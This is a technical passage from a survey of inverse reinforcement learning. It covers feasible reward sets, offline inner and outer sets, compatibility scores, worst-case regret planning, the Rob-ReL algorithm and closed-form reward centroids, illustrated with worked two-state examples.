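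The main test world has four paths, each with its own randomly drawn chance of moving forward, and a goal on one of them. The table shows how many samples each method needed to bring regret below 0.4, on a scale where 0 is the best policy and 1 the worst.

| Method | Simulator? | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | yes | 1,900 |
| AceIRL, full version | no | 10,780 |
| Random exploration | no | 17,840 |
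| AceIRL, simple version | no | 24,180 |

A simulator helped a lot in practice, although the worst-case bounds are the same with and without one. On three smaller benchmarks, random exploration did about as well as AceIRL or slightly worse.

### Is the inverse problem harder than the ordinary one?

The 2021 and 2022 papers both left open whether inverse reinforcement learning is inherently harder than reinforcement learning. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, answer that it is "not much harder" in a certain sense. They estimate the function that turns any choice of V and A into a reward in the feasible set. They measure the distance between the estimated and true sets by comparing the rewards that the two functions produce from the same V and A, and this distance must be small for every V and A. The Hausdorff distance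 is never larger, because it matches each reward to the nearest one in the other set. They also show that AceIRL's criterion can give a perfect score when the estimated set is far from the true one, because it doesn't properly account for errors in the estimated dynamics.

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm for existing recordings uses the principle of pessimism from reinforcement learning. Where data are scarce, it lowers the estimated reward so that, with high probability, the estimate never exceeds the true reward. An agent that plans with this estimate therefore does not favor actions that look good only because few recordings contain them. The number of episodes required is polynomial in the size of the problem and grows when the recordings rarely cover the states that matter. Zhao and colleagues prove nearly matching lower bounds. They also extend the guarantees to a target environment,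 but only if it is sufficiently similar to the source.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that efficiently finds a nearly optimal policy can be used as part of an efficient algorithm for finding a single reward under which the observed experts are nearly optimal. Estimating the whole set is closer to reward-free exploration, in which an agent explores before it is told the reward and must be ready for any reward. Metelli and colleagues point out that lower bounds for reward-free exploration also combine a log(1/δ) term with a term in the number of states.

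### Inner and outer sets for fixed recordings

Often the learner has a fixed collection of recordings and cannot ask for more. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that the learner cannot then recover the feasible set, even from infinitely many recordings, unless they cover all states and actions. Whether a reward explains the expert's behavior depends on where the other actions would have led, and the recordings contain no information about actions that nobody tried.

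They first relax the definition of the set. Earlier work required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states it never reaches. They require only that it achieves the highest value from the starting state. They then replace the unknown set with two sets that the learner can estimate:

- The inner set contains the rewards that explain the expert wherever the untried actions lead.
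- The outer set contains the rewards that explain the expert for at least one possibility of where they lead.

The true set always lies between the two, and no tighter pair is learnable from the same data.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose all recordings show the expert staying in state 1. Let m be the larger of r21 and r22. The true condition is r11 ≥ 0.1 r12 + 0.9 m, but the learner doesn't know that action 2 leads to state 2. If action 2 led back to state 1, the condition would be r11 ≥ r12. Checking all the possibilities shows that a reward is in the inner set if it satisfies both inequalities, and in the outer set if it satisfies at least one.

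| Reward | r11 ≥ r12 | r11 ≥ 0.1 r12 + 0.9 m | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | yes | yes | consistent |
| (0.5, 1, 0.2, 0) | no | yes | undecided (in fact consistent) |
| (0.5, 0, 1, 0) | yes | no | undecided (in fact inconsistent) |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | no | no | inconsistent |

The second row illustrates what Lazzati and colleagues call "a bitter lesson". If the recordings come only from a deterministic expert, every reward in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action in that state. The learner can never be sure of a reward under which the expert gives up an immediate gain for a later benefit, so the method comes close to copying the policy. The remedy is to add recordings of someone who tries other actions. If these cover every action in every state, the inner and outer sets both equal the true set.

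With finite data, the learner is also uncertain about the actions that appear in the recordings. The algorithm PIRLO therefore considers all dynamics that are plausible given the data. It removes from the inner set any reward that might not belong there, and adds to the outer set any reward that it cannot safely exclude. The true set then lies between the two estimates with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee adds a term that grows as H⁶ to the bound on the number of exploratory recordings.

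To test a proposed reward, PIRLO compares the lowest plausible Q-value of the expert's action with the highest plausible Q-value of each alternative. If the expert's value is at least as high everywhere along the expert's path, the reward belongs to the inner set. The test for the outer set instead compares the expert's highest plausible value with each alternative's lowest. The test runs in polynomial time, and Lazzati and colleagues applied it to highway driving data to check rewards that people can understand.

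A reward in the inner set can still be unsafe to transfer. The set contains both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.9, −1, 1, 0), which favour opposite actions in the target environment.

### From membership to a score

All these methods become impractical when there are many states. The set is defined by at least one inequality for each action the expert avoids in each state, and the lower bound on the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of states. Knowing that similar states have similar dynamics doesn't remove the difficulty, because the learner still doesn't know what the expert would do in states where it hasn't been observed. According to *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024), no earlier algorithm for estimating the feasible set could handle large state spaces.

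They gave up describing the set and instead score any reward that someone proposes. As *Reward Compatibility* explains, a reward is more compatible with the demonstrations the closer the expert comes to the best possible performance under that reward. The score is the gap between the two,

C(r) = V⋆(s₀; r) − V(s₀; πE, r),

which is the expert's regret if r were its reward. The feasible set, in its relaxed definition, contains exactly the rewards with C(r) = 0. Inverse reinforcement learning then becomes a classification task, in which the learner accepts a reward if its score is below a threshold.

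Suppose the expert in the two-state example starts in state 1 and stays there. Under (0.5, 0, 0.6, 0), the expert earns 5 but could have earned 5.4 by moving, so the score is 0.4. Under (0.5, 0, 1, 0), the expert could have earned 9, so the score is 4. Neither reward belongs to the feasible set, but the first comes much closer to explaining the behaviour. A yes-or-no membership test doesn't show this difference, and a small estimation error can change its result.

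The score is also easier to estimate. The learner can estimate the expert's value under a proposed reward by averaging the return over recordings. If returns lie between −10 and 10, about 740 recordings are enough to get within 1 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence, however many states there are. Finding the best possible value still requires exploration or a model of the dynamics. *Reward Compatibility* shows that this approach makes learning sample-efficient without further assumptions about structure, and extends the score to imperfect experts. Villin and colleagues instead make learning efficient by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

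A score requires a fixed scale for the rewards. Dividing (0.5, 0, 1, 0) by 10 lowers its score from 4 to 0.4 without changing the behaviour it favours. The zero reward always has a perfect score of 0. The rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −18, 2, 2) also score 0, so a perfect score does not show that a reward will transfer.

### Choosing a representation

Which form is most useful depends on what the learner wants to do with the set.

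| Form | Convenient for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear inequalities | searching the set with a linear programme | their number grows with the number of states |
| Free parameters V and A | generating members, for example to average them | limits on the size of rewards are awkward to impose |
| Inner and outer sets | knowing which rewards the data confirm or exclude | may leave many rewards undecided |
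| Compatibility score | judging a proposed reward in a large state space | does not supply rewards to judge |

These forms can be combined. A reward has a score of at most ε exactly when there are numbers v(s), one for each state, such that

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) for every state and action, and v(s₀) − V(s₀; πE, r) ≤ ε.

The first condition ensures that v is at least the optimal value everywhere, and the optimal value itself satisfies it. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so a linear programme can search all rewards with a score below the threshold if the state space is small enough. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues use inequalities of this kind in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026).

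### Several interacting agents

With several agents, what is best for one depends on what the others do, so they are usually assumed to play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In 2024, *On Feasible Rewards In Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* characterised all the reward functions that explain a given equilibrium. The ambiguity can extend to what kind of game the agents are playing. If two drivers always keep to the right, each may simply prefer the right, or they may not care which side they use as long as they both use the same one. If one driver moved to the left, the other would stay on the right in the first case and follow in the second. The paper addresses this ambiguity by rewarding each agent for randomness, as in the soft-optimal model, which gives the game a unique equilibrium. It then analyses how estimation errors affect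 the performance of the policies learned from that equilibrium.

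## Choosing for the worst case (2025)

After describing the feasible set, a learner still has to choose a policy for the target environment. If it has no reason to think one consistent reward more likely than another, it can choose the policy that does best in the worst case. Syed and Schapire's game used this approach, but its adversary could pick rewards that the demonstrations rule out. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018), Huang, Wu and colleagues limited the adversary to consistent rewards and judged policies by their return. In 2025 Lazzati and Metelli replaced the return with regret and extended the rule to uses of a reward other than planning.

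### Worst return or worst regret

Huang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w between −1 and 1, and that the expert's return is within ε of the best possible. Their rule is

max over π of min over consistent w of [ w · μ(π) ].

The feature counts μ(π) can come from the target environment, as long as it has the same features as the source.

They illustrate the rule with two routes. The top route is worth 100 under one set of weights and 70 under another, and the bottom route is worth 90 under both. The expert takes the top route. If ε is 25, both sets of weights are consistent with this choice. A method like Syed and Schapire's also takes the top route, because the bottom one does worse than the expert under the first set of weights. The new rule takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

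Huang and colleagues prove that a learner with a fast planner can find the best policy under this rule in polynomial time. To check whether some weights are consistent, the learner uses the planner to find the best policy for them and compares its return with the expert's. If the difference is more than ε, that policy gives an inequality that excludes the weights. The exact algorithm is slow, so they also give a faster one in which the learner and the adversary repeatedly respond to each other's past choices, with random noise added. After T rounds, the average policy falls short of the best by an amount that shrinks as 1/√T.

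In one experiment, the expert acted on a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, and the learner had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that also had a fifth type. The learner avoided the new terrain completely and otherwise preferred the same terrain as the expert. A baseline that gave the new terrain a random weight sometimes crossed it. The worst-case rule makes avoiding the new terrain almost inevitable, because the demonstrations do not rule out that it has the lowest weight allowed.

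The worst-case return can be the same for every policy, in which case the rule cannot choose between them. Suppose every state-action pair has its own feature, as in the two-state example. A reward of −1 everywhere is then consistent with any optimal expert, and under it every policy earns −1/(1 − γ), the lowest possible return. Regret avoids this problem because every policy has zero regret under a constant reward. In the two-route example, the largest regret is 20 for the top route and 10 for the bottom one. Taking the top route a third of the time lowers the largest regret to 6.7.

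### Feedback as a constraint, use as a loss

Lazzati and Metelli divide the problem into what the learner knows about the reward and what the reward will be used for. They call the knowledge "feedback", which can be any statement that restricts the true reward to some set. Examples are "this policy is optimal" and the weaker "this policy is within t of optimal". A person may also say which of two recorded trajectories is better, or watch two drivers and say who drives better. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every piece of feedback.

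The intended use, called the application in the paper, consists of a set of options and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad it is to choose option x if r is the true reward.

| Application | The learner chooses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in a target environment | a policy | its regret there |
| Imitation | a policy | the difference between its value and the expert's |
| Comparing two policies | a number | its distance from the true difference in value |
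| Learning the reward itself | a reward | its distance from the true reward |

The true reward could be any member of the feasible set, so Lazzati and Metelli choose the option x that minimises

max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x).

The paper calls this minimum the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application. It is the loss the learner may still suffer after making the best choice. If it is too large, the learner needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

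Skalse and colleagues also judged ambiguity by the intended use, but they asked only whether all consistent rewards lead to the same result. Lazzati and Metelli use an example with one state, three actions and a single step to show why it helps to also measure how much an agent can lose. The feasible set contains only two rewards, (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0), where Δ is small. The best action is different under each, so the ambiguity is harmful by Skalse and colleagues' test, but an agent that takes action 1 loses at most Δ.

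A random choice can do slightly better. If the agent takes action 2 with probability Δ/(1 + Δ) and action 1 otherwise, it loses Δ/(1 + Δ) under either reward. For Δ = 0.1 this is about 0.09. (Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing between the two actions with equal probability, which cannot be right, because it loses 0.5 under the first reward.)

More feedback can only shrink the feasible set, so it never raises the uninformativeness. A learner that can choose its next piece of feedback can therefore pick the kind whose least helpful answer would reduce uninformativeness the most. Stronger assumptions about the expert also reduce it. For example, assuming the expert is optimal leaves fewer feasible rewards than assuming it is within t of optimal. However, if the expert is not optimal, the true reward may lie outside the smaller set, and the guarantee no longer holds.

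### When the output is a reward

Sometimes the learner must output a reward rather than a policy, for instance because nobody knows yet how the reward will be used. If the loss is a distance between rewards, the worst-case rule selects the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, which is the point with the smallest distance to its farthest member. That distance is the uninformativeness.

The centre may lie outside the feasible set. Suppose there are three rewards to learn, each between −1 and 1, and the feedback is that collecting each of them once gives a return of at least 1. The feasible set is then a tetrahedron with corners (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). Lazzati and Metelli use this set as an example. We measure distance by the largest difference in any entry. Each entry ranges from −1 to 1 over the set, so only 0 is within 1 of all its possible values. The centre is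 therefore (0, 0, 0), which is outside the set because its entries add up to less than 1. The best member of the set is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which can be wrong by up to 4/3. The average of the set, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), can be wrong by up to 1.5.

The same can happen when the reward is only a step towards a policy. Suppose one state has three actions and the true reward is either (1, 0, 0.5) or (0, 1, 0.5). Planning with either of these loses 1 if the other is true. Planning with (0, 0, 1) makes the agent take action 3, which loses 0.5 in both cases. This reward is certainly false, but it leads to the single action with the smallest worst-case loss. Adding all weighted averages of the two rewards to the feasible set doesn't help, because none of them makes action 3 the only best one. The first version of the paper, *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), already emphasised that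 a reward from outside the feasible set can be the better choice. Inverse reinforcement learning methods had always looked for a reward inside it.

How much the centre helps depends on the loss. For an ordinary distance, choosing the centre instead of an arbitrary member can at most halve the worst-case error. The two members that are furthest apart are each no further from the centre than the uninformativeness, so by the triangle inequality the distance between them is at most twice the uninformativeness. If the distance is Euclidean, the reduction is at least 29 per cent, by a theorem Heinrich Jung published in 1901.

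The loss for planning does not obey the triangle inequality, so the gain can be much larger. In the source environment, a learner that picks the zero reward may get the worst possible policy, while one that picks a reward for which only the expert's policy is optimal has no regret. This gain comes only from avoiding the zero reward, and Ng and Russell's margin rule also avoids it.

### Why the rewards need a bound

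The feasible set of an optimal expert contains every positive multiple of its members, so a policy with a regret of 1 under one member has a regret of 1,000 under another. Without a limit on the size of rewards, the worst-case regret of a policy is therefore either zero or infinite.

In their later paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which it is infinite for every policy. In the source environment, every action leads out of the starting state, and the expert takes action 1, which leads to state 1. In the target environment, action 1 keeps the agent in the starting state, and the other actions lead to states other than state 1. For any k > 0, two of the consistent rewards are:

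- 0 for every action in the starting state and k everywhere else. In the source, every policy earns the same under this reward. In the target, an agent that stays in the starting state earns nothing, while one that leaves earns γk/(1 − γ).
- k for action 1 in the starting state, k for every action in state 1, and 0 for everything else. In the source, the expert earns the most possible. In the target, an agent that always takes action 1 earns k/(1 − γ), and one that leaves at once earns nothing.

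An agent that always stays has regret proportional to k under the first reward. An agent that takes any other action in the starting state, even with a small probability, has regret proportional to k under the second. Both regrets grow without limit as k grows, so worst-case regret can't be used to rank policies. The planning rule therefore considers only consistent rewards inside the hypercube, where every entry lies between −1 and 1.

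If the expert is optimal, the size of the hypercube doesn't affect the choice of policy. Doubling its sides doubles every reward in the set, and therefore every regret, so the same policy still has the smallest maximum regret. The shape of the bounded region does affect the choice, because limiting the entries of the reward excludes different reward functions than limiting the values that the reward produces.

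If the expert is noisy, the bound on the size of the reward entries matters too. Suppose a Boltzmann expert in the two-state world behaves as it would under (1, 0, 0, 0), with γ = 0.9. If no entry may be larger than 5 in absolute value, moving out of state 2 is optimal in the target environment under every consistent reward. If entries may be as large as 6, the set of consistent rewards also contains (5.8, −6, 6, 6), under which staying in state 2 is worth 60 and moving out is worth 58.2. The expert's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the bound.

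### Why the planning version is hard to compute

The worst reward for a given policy π′ maximises V⋆(r) − V(π′; r) over the bounded feasible set. The value of π′ is linear in the reward, and V⋆ is the maximum of many such linear functions, one for each deterministic policy, so the difference is convex. A convex function on such a set reaches its maximum at a corner, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of entries in the reward. A search that moves to better neighbouring corners may stop at a local maximum.

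We can also solve the problem exactly by using one linear programme for each deterministic policy to find the reward under which that policy beats π′ by the most. This takes four linear programmes in the two-state example, but about 10⁶⁰ with 100 states and 4 actions.

Huang and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they leave out V⋆, the best possible return. For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the weights, and minimising a linear function over a convex set is easy. Subtracting V⋆ makes the criterion more informative but much harder to compute, and Lazzati and Metelli give no general algorithm for planning with it.

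### Rob-ReL

Rob-ReL is an algorithm for comparing two policies. The learner has to estimate how much more return policy π₁ earns than policy π₂ under the unknown reward. The feedback may consist of demonstrations that are within a known amount t of optimal, comparisons of trajectories, and comparisons of policies. For example, someone might want to know how strongly a passenger would prefer one driving style to another.

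This problem is easier because its loss has no maximum over policies. The difference in return is linear in the reward, since it is the dot product of the reward with the difference between the two occupancy measures. The feasible set is convex. Let m and M be the smallest and largest differences in return across all consistent rewards. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the uninformativeness is half the range, (M − m)/2. If m is above zero, π₁ is better under every consistent reward.

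Rob-ReL works as follows:

1. It estimates the occupancy measures of all the policies from recordings.
2. It explores the environments in which the experts acted, because checking that an expert is within t of optimal requires knowing the best possible return there.
3. It computes m and M with a method that attaches a penalty to each constraint. The method alternates between a small change to the reward, which improves the objective minus the penalties, and a small change to the penalties, which rise for constraints that the reward violates.
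4. It returns the midpoint and half the range.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimate is at most the uninformativeness plus ε, and the reported uninformativeness is correct to within ε. For N states, k actions and episodes of H steps, the number of recordings needed per policy is on the order of H⁵Nk/(ε²ξ²), up to logarithmic factors, where ξ > 0 is a margin by which at least one reward must satisfy every constraint. Exploration requires up to N times more recordings. An exactly optimal expert has zero regret, and regret is never negative, so no reward can satisfy the constraint of exact optimality with a positive margin. The guarantee therefore applies when the expert is assumed to be nearly optimal, within a known tolerance, but not when it is assumed to be exactly optimal, as in most earlier work.

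The required recordings include some of each policy running in the target environment. Rob-ReL can therefore help choose between two policies that someone has already run there, but it doesn't find a new one.

### The road experiment

Lazzati and Metelli tested the algorithm on a short road with three lanes. Some places on the road contain a ball, a square or a triangle, and a simulated person called Alice values reaching them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. An agent drives for five steps, and its attempts to change lane sometimes fail. Under Alice's reward, a policy that always steers right earns 0.39 more than one that always steers left.

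The learner received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, all consistent with this reward. Rob-ReL ran for 1,200 iterations, which took a few seconds on a laptop, and produced these results.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest difference under any consistent reward | −0.62 |
| Largest difference | 1.02 |
| Estimate (midpoint) | 0.20 |
| Largest possible error of the estimate | 0.82 |
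| Largest possible error with an arbitrary consistent reward | 1.64 |
| Actual error of the estimate | 0.19 |

The range includes both negative and positive numbers, so the feedback did not even determine which policy Alice prefers. The largest possible error is about twice the true difference. A learner that had picked one consistent reward would have reported a single number with no indication of this uncertainty.

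The experiment does not show that the robust estimate is usually more accurate. The largest possible error at the midpoint of a range is always half that at either end, so the reduction from 1.64 to 0.82 follows from arithmetic. The actual error of 0.19 depends on the reward the experimenters chose for Alice. If her reward had been at either end of the feasible set, the error would have been 0.82.

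The problem also has only three unknown numbers, which made it possible to draw the feasible set and check the results against a fine grid of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment didn't test its guarantee for finite data. Even for this small road, with ε and ξ both 0.1, the expression for the number of recordings per policy comes to about 1.1 billion.

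### The price of caution

Critics usually object that a worst-case rule gives an implausible reward as much influence as a likely one. In the example with the rewards (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), suppose the first is true with probability 0.9. Action 1 then has an expected loss of 0.1, while the safe action 3 always loses 0.5. Brown and colleagues' method can balance the average against the bad cases, but it needs a probability for every reward.

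Lazzati and Metelli answer that the learner may not have such probabilities. If the only information available is that the true reward is in the feasible set, the largest loss over the set is the tightest guarantee the learner can give. This argument is good when a mistake would be serious and a safe option exists. It is weaker when every option has a large worst-case loss, because small differences between extreme rewards then determine which policy the rule chooses.

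The rule also requires assumptions about which rewards are plausible. The hypercube includes some rewards fully and excludes the rest, instead of weighting each one as a prior would. In the two-state world with a Boltzmann expert, raising the limit from 5 to 6 was enough that some consistent rewards favored leaving state 2 and others didn't. In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli themselves say the worst-case rule may be "too conservative" and that it is unclear what bias the hypercube introduces compared with another bounded set.

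## Choosing the average reward, or centroid (2025–2026)

Under a worst-case rule, one implausible reward can determine the policy. Averaging over the consistent rewards avoids this. It also takes little computation, because the policy with the smallest average regret is the best policy for the mean reward, as Ramachandran and Amir had proved. But the average depends on which rewards are included and how they are weighted. In September 2025 Lazzati and Metelli proposed a set of rewards whose average, the centroid, has a formula simple enough that a learner can compute it directly from the demonstrations. They published the work at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, in May 2026.

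### Best case, worst case and average

The learner wants low regret in the target environment, but it can't compute that regret because it doesn't know the expert's reward. Lazzati and Metelli sort earlier methods by what each one minimises instead. Best-case methods minimise regret under a single consistent reward, chosen arbitrarily. Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret over a bounded part of the feasible set. Average methods, such as Ramachandran and Amir's, minimise

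∫ w(r) [ max over π of V(s₀′; π, p′, r) − V(s₀′; π′, p′, r) ] dr, over all consistent rewards r,

where w(r) is the weight on the reward r. The margin rules of Ng and Russell and of Ratliff and colleagues form a fourth group, the heuristics, which mainly suit imitation.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer averages because best-case methods are too optimistic and worst-case methods too conservative. In Bayesian work, the weights in the average describe how plausible each reward is. Lazzati and Metelli instead use their weights, w, as a mathematical tool that replaces an unknown regret with one the learner can minimise, without assuming that the expert's reward comes from w. They therefore need another standard for choosing w, and their standard is that, before any demonstrations, w should give the same total weight to every policy the expert might follow.

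### How the hypercube favours some policies

The usual choice, a uniform prior over the hypercube, fails this standard. In the two-state example, the conditions for a consistent reward, r11 ≥ (1 − γ) r12 + γ r21 and r21 ≥ r22, reduce to r11 ≥ r21 ≥ r22 as γ tends to 1. Then r12 can take any value between −1 and 1, which contributes a factor of 2 to the volume. The other three entries range over a cube of volume 8, and only one of their six possible orders meets the conditions, which leaves a volume of 8/6. The set of rewards consistent with the expert's policy therefore has a volume of 2 × 8/6 = 8/3.

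The hypercube has a volume of 16, so an even split among the four deterministic policies would give each 4. The policy that stays in state 1 and plays action 2 in state 2 also gets 8/3, while each of the two policies that move to state 2 gets 16/3. Moving has an advantage because an agent in state 2 can choose the better of two rewards forever, while an agent that stays in state 1 has only r11. A learner with this prior therefore starts with a two-thirds probability that the expert will move. At γ = 0.9 the bias is slightly smaller, and the expert's policy has a volume of 2.8.

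Restricting rewards to the hypercube also affects noisy experts unequally. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and λ = β = 1. The expert's policy then fixes the difference between the two rewards at log(π(1)/π(2)), so the consistent rewards form a line, and the hypercube is a square. If the expert chooses each action half the time, the part of the line inside the square is the full diagonal, which has length 2 measured along one axis. If the expert chooses one action a third of the time, that length falls to 1.31. If the expert chooses one action more than about 88 per cent of the time, the line misses the square, because two rewards between −1 and 1 cannot differ by more than 2.

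### Bounding values and advantages instead

To treat policies equally, Lazzati and Metelli bound the values V(s) and advantages A(s, a) that a reward produces, rather than the reward itself. If the values and advantages of the consistent rewards fill a box, we can compute the volume of this set of rewards from the volume of the box. The map from values and advantages to rewards is linear, so it multiplies every volume by the absolute value of its determinant.

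For a policy π, that factor is |det(I − γPπ)|, where Pπ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under π. The avoided actions don't affect the factor, because each of their rewards includes its own advantage, which can vary freely.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the matrix I − γPπ for a policy that stays in state 1 has 0.1 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so its determinant is 0.01. For a policy that moves, the rows are (1, −0.9) and (0, 0.1), and the determinant is 0.1. The same box of values and advantages would therefore give moving policies ten times the volume of staying policies. To correct for this, Lazzati and Metelli make the bound on values depend on the policy:

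|V(s)| ≤ C₁ c(π) and |A(s, a)| ≤ C₂, with c(π) = |det(I − γPπ)|^(−1/n),

where n is the number of states and C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. Here c(π) is 10 for staying and about 3.16 for moving. The volumes are then

- 0.01 × (20 C₁)² × C₂² = 4 C₁² C₂² for a policy that stays, and
- 0.1 × (6.32 C₁)² × C₂² = 4 C₁² C₂² for a policy that moves.

In general, with k actions, the determinant cancels and every deterministic policy gets a volume of 2ⁿ C₁ⁿ C₂^(n(k−1)).

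Noisy experts need no correction factor. Their policy fixes the advantages, so only the n values are free, and the effect of the shaping map on volume is the same for every policy. The constant C₂ only has to be large enough for the advantages to fit. If every action has a probability of at least π_min, then λ log(1/π_min) is enough for a soft-optimal expert. (For a Boltzmann expert with k actions, the paper gives β log(1/(k π_min)), which can be too small. If the expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the less frequent action has an advantage of −2.2β, but this bound allows only −1.6β. Using β log(1/π_min) fixes the problem.)

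In the two-state example, the new set is much larger than the hypercube, although Lazzati and Metelli describe the two as close in size if the constants are suitable. The set contains the hypercube only if C₁ is at least about 3.16 and C₂ is at least 20. At these minimum values, its volume is 64,000, which is 4,000 times that of the hypercube. (The paper's proposition gives 19 as sufficient for both constants, but this is slightly too small for C₂, because moving has an advantage of −20 under the reward (1, −1, −1, −1).) The centroid depends on the set's shape but not on its size.

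### The three formulas

Every consistent reward is the advantage A(s, a) plus a shaping term built from V, and the centroid is the average of these rewards. Each V(s) ranges over an interval symmetric around zero, so it averages to zero. The shaping term therefore also averages to zero, leaving only the average of A(s, a).

For a soft-optimal expert, A(s, a) is fixed at λ log π(a|s). Rescaling a reward or adding a constant is harmless, so we can divide by λ to get log π(a|s). The Boltzmann case works the same way. For an optimal expert, the expert's action has an advantage of 0. The other actions have advantages between −C₂ and 0, which average −C₂/2. Adding C₂/2 to every entry and dividing by C₂/2 gives 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others.

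| Model of behaviour | Centroid | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action and 0 for others in visited states, 1/k in unvisited states | deterministic expert |
| Soft-optimal | log π(a\|s) | the expert visits every state |
| Boltzmann | log( π(a\|s) / maxᵦ π(b\|s) ), with the maximum over all actions b | the expert visits every state |

The entry for unvisited states comes from averaging over every way of completing the policy, because the learner doesn't know what the expert would do there. The equal volumes give every completion the same weight, and each action is chosen in 1/k of them. Its average advantage is therefore −(C₂/2)(k − 1)/k, which becomes 1/k after the same rescaling.

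All three centroids are safe to use in the source environment. For a noisy expert, the centroid differs from the true reward only by potential shaping and scale, so both have the same best policy. A learner can therefore do better than a noisy expert by always taking the best action. For an optimal expert, the centroid gives the highest possible reward at every step to an agent that follows the expert, and less to an agent that deviates.

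### Estimating a centroid from recordings

The learner does not need to know the source dynamics or discount factor, because both affect a consistent reward only through the shaping term. It needs only recordings of the expert, without a simulator or exploration, whereas estimating the whole feasible set requires data about every action in every state.

For an optimal expert, the algorithm assigns 1 to each recorded state-action pair, 0 to the other actions in recorded states, and 1/k to every action in the remaining states. The estimate is exactly right once the recordings contain every state the expert can visit. Let q be the smallest probability that one recording reaches any given one of these states. A particular state is then missing from all N recordings with probability at most (1 − q)^N, which is at most exp(−qN). Adding this up over m states, we find that

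N ≥ log(m/δ)/q

recordings are enough with probability 1 − δ, provided that each recording has at least as many steps as there are states. For 100 states, q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 77 recordings.

For noisy experts, the learner estimates how often the expert takes each action, counting only the first visit to a state in each recording to simplify the analysis. It then raises any frequency below a chosen π_min to that level, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined, and takes logarithms. For a soft-optimal expert, the stated bound on the number of recordings is

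N ≥ 16 log²(4nk/δ) / (q ε² π_min)

for an error of at most ε in every entry. With the same numbers as before, 5 actions, ε = 0.1 and π_min = 0.05, it comes to about 36 million recordings. The proof actually gives a bound 20 times as high. An error in a probability can grow by a factor of 1/π_min when we take the logarithm, and the number of recordings grows with the square of the required accuracy, so the proof supports only π_min² in the denominator. A bound on relative errors would bring back the single power.

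An error of ε in the centroid changes the best achievable value in the target environment by at most ε/(1 − γ′), where γ′ is the discount factor there. This bound applies to value under the centroid, so it does not limit regret under the expert's reward. The method also requires a list of all states, and Lazzati and Metelli leave large and continuous environments to future work.

### Opposite choices in the two-state example

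In the target environment, the agent starts in state 2 and can stay or move to state 1. We compare several summaries of the same demonstrations, with γ = 0.9 throughout.

The average over the hypercube approaches (1/2, 0, 0, −1/2) as γ tends to 1, because 1/2, 0 and −1/2 are the averages of the largest, middle and smallest of three random numbers between −1 and 1. Under this reward, moving is worth −0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 4 in the target environment, and staying is worth 0. The exact average for γ = 0.9 is slightly different but also favors moving.

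| Reward used for planning | Stay in state 2 | Move to state 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin rule, (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 9 | move |
| Hypercube average, (0.52, −0.05, 0.05, −0.48) | 0.5 | 4.2 | move |
| Closed-form centroid, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 10 | 9 | stay |

The worst-case rule also favours moving. An agent that stays has a maximum regret of 18 over the consistent rewards in the hypercube, reached when the reward is (1, 0, −1, −1). An agent that moves and then remains in state 1 has a maximum regret of about 7.7, reached under (−0.8, 1, −1, −1), where going back and forth between the states would be better. If it chooses at random between remaining in state 1 and going back and forth, with a probability of 0.84 for remaining, its maximum regret falls to about 6.4, the lowest possible.

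The two averages lead to different choices because the two sets differ in how large a penalty they allow for moving to state 2. The hypercube limits this penalty by keeping r12 at or above −1, so the first inequality implies that r21 can exceed r11 by at most 0.2. A learner that averages over the hypercube therefore infers that state 1 is probably better. Staying in state 2 is the right choice in the target environment under only about 15 per cent of the consistent rewards in the hypercube.

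The set that Lazzati and Metelli use allows much larger penalties. The values of the two states vary independently over the same range, so each state is equally likely to be the better one, even though the expert never moved to state 2. The expert's choice of action 1 in state 2 then makes staying more likely to be right. With the smallest constants for which the set contains the hypercube, staying is right under about two thirds of the consistent rewards.

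The disagreement therefore depends on how large a one-time penalty can plausibly be relative to a reward the agent collects at every step. The demonstrations contain no information about this. If the true reward is (1, 0, 0, 0), the closed-form centroid gives a regret of 9 and the other summaries give none. If the true reward is (0.9, −1, 1, 0), the centroid gives no regret and moving gives a regret of 1.9.

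Seeing more of the expert's behavior can also reverse the action an agent chooses under the centroid. If the expert starts only in state 1, the learner never sees it in state 2, and the centroid is (1, 0, 1/2, 1/2). Moving is then worth 9.5 and staying 5, so the agent moves. Once the learner sees the expert take action 1 in state 2, the agent stays, even though both actions in that state led to the same place in the source environment.

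### When the centroid amounts to copying

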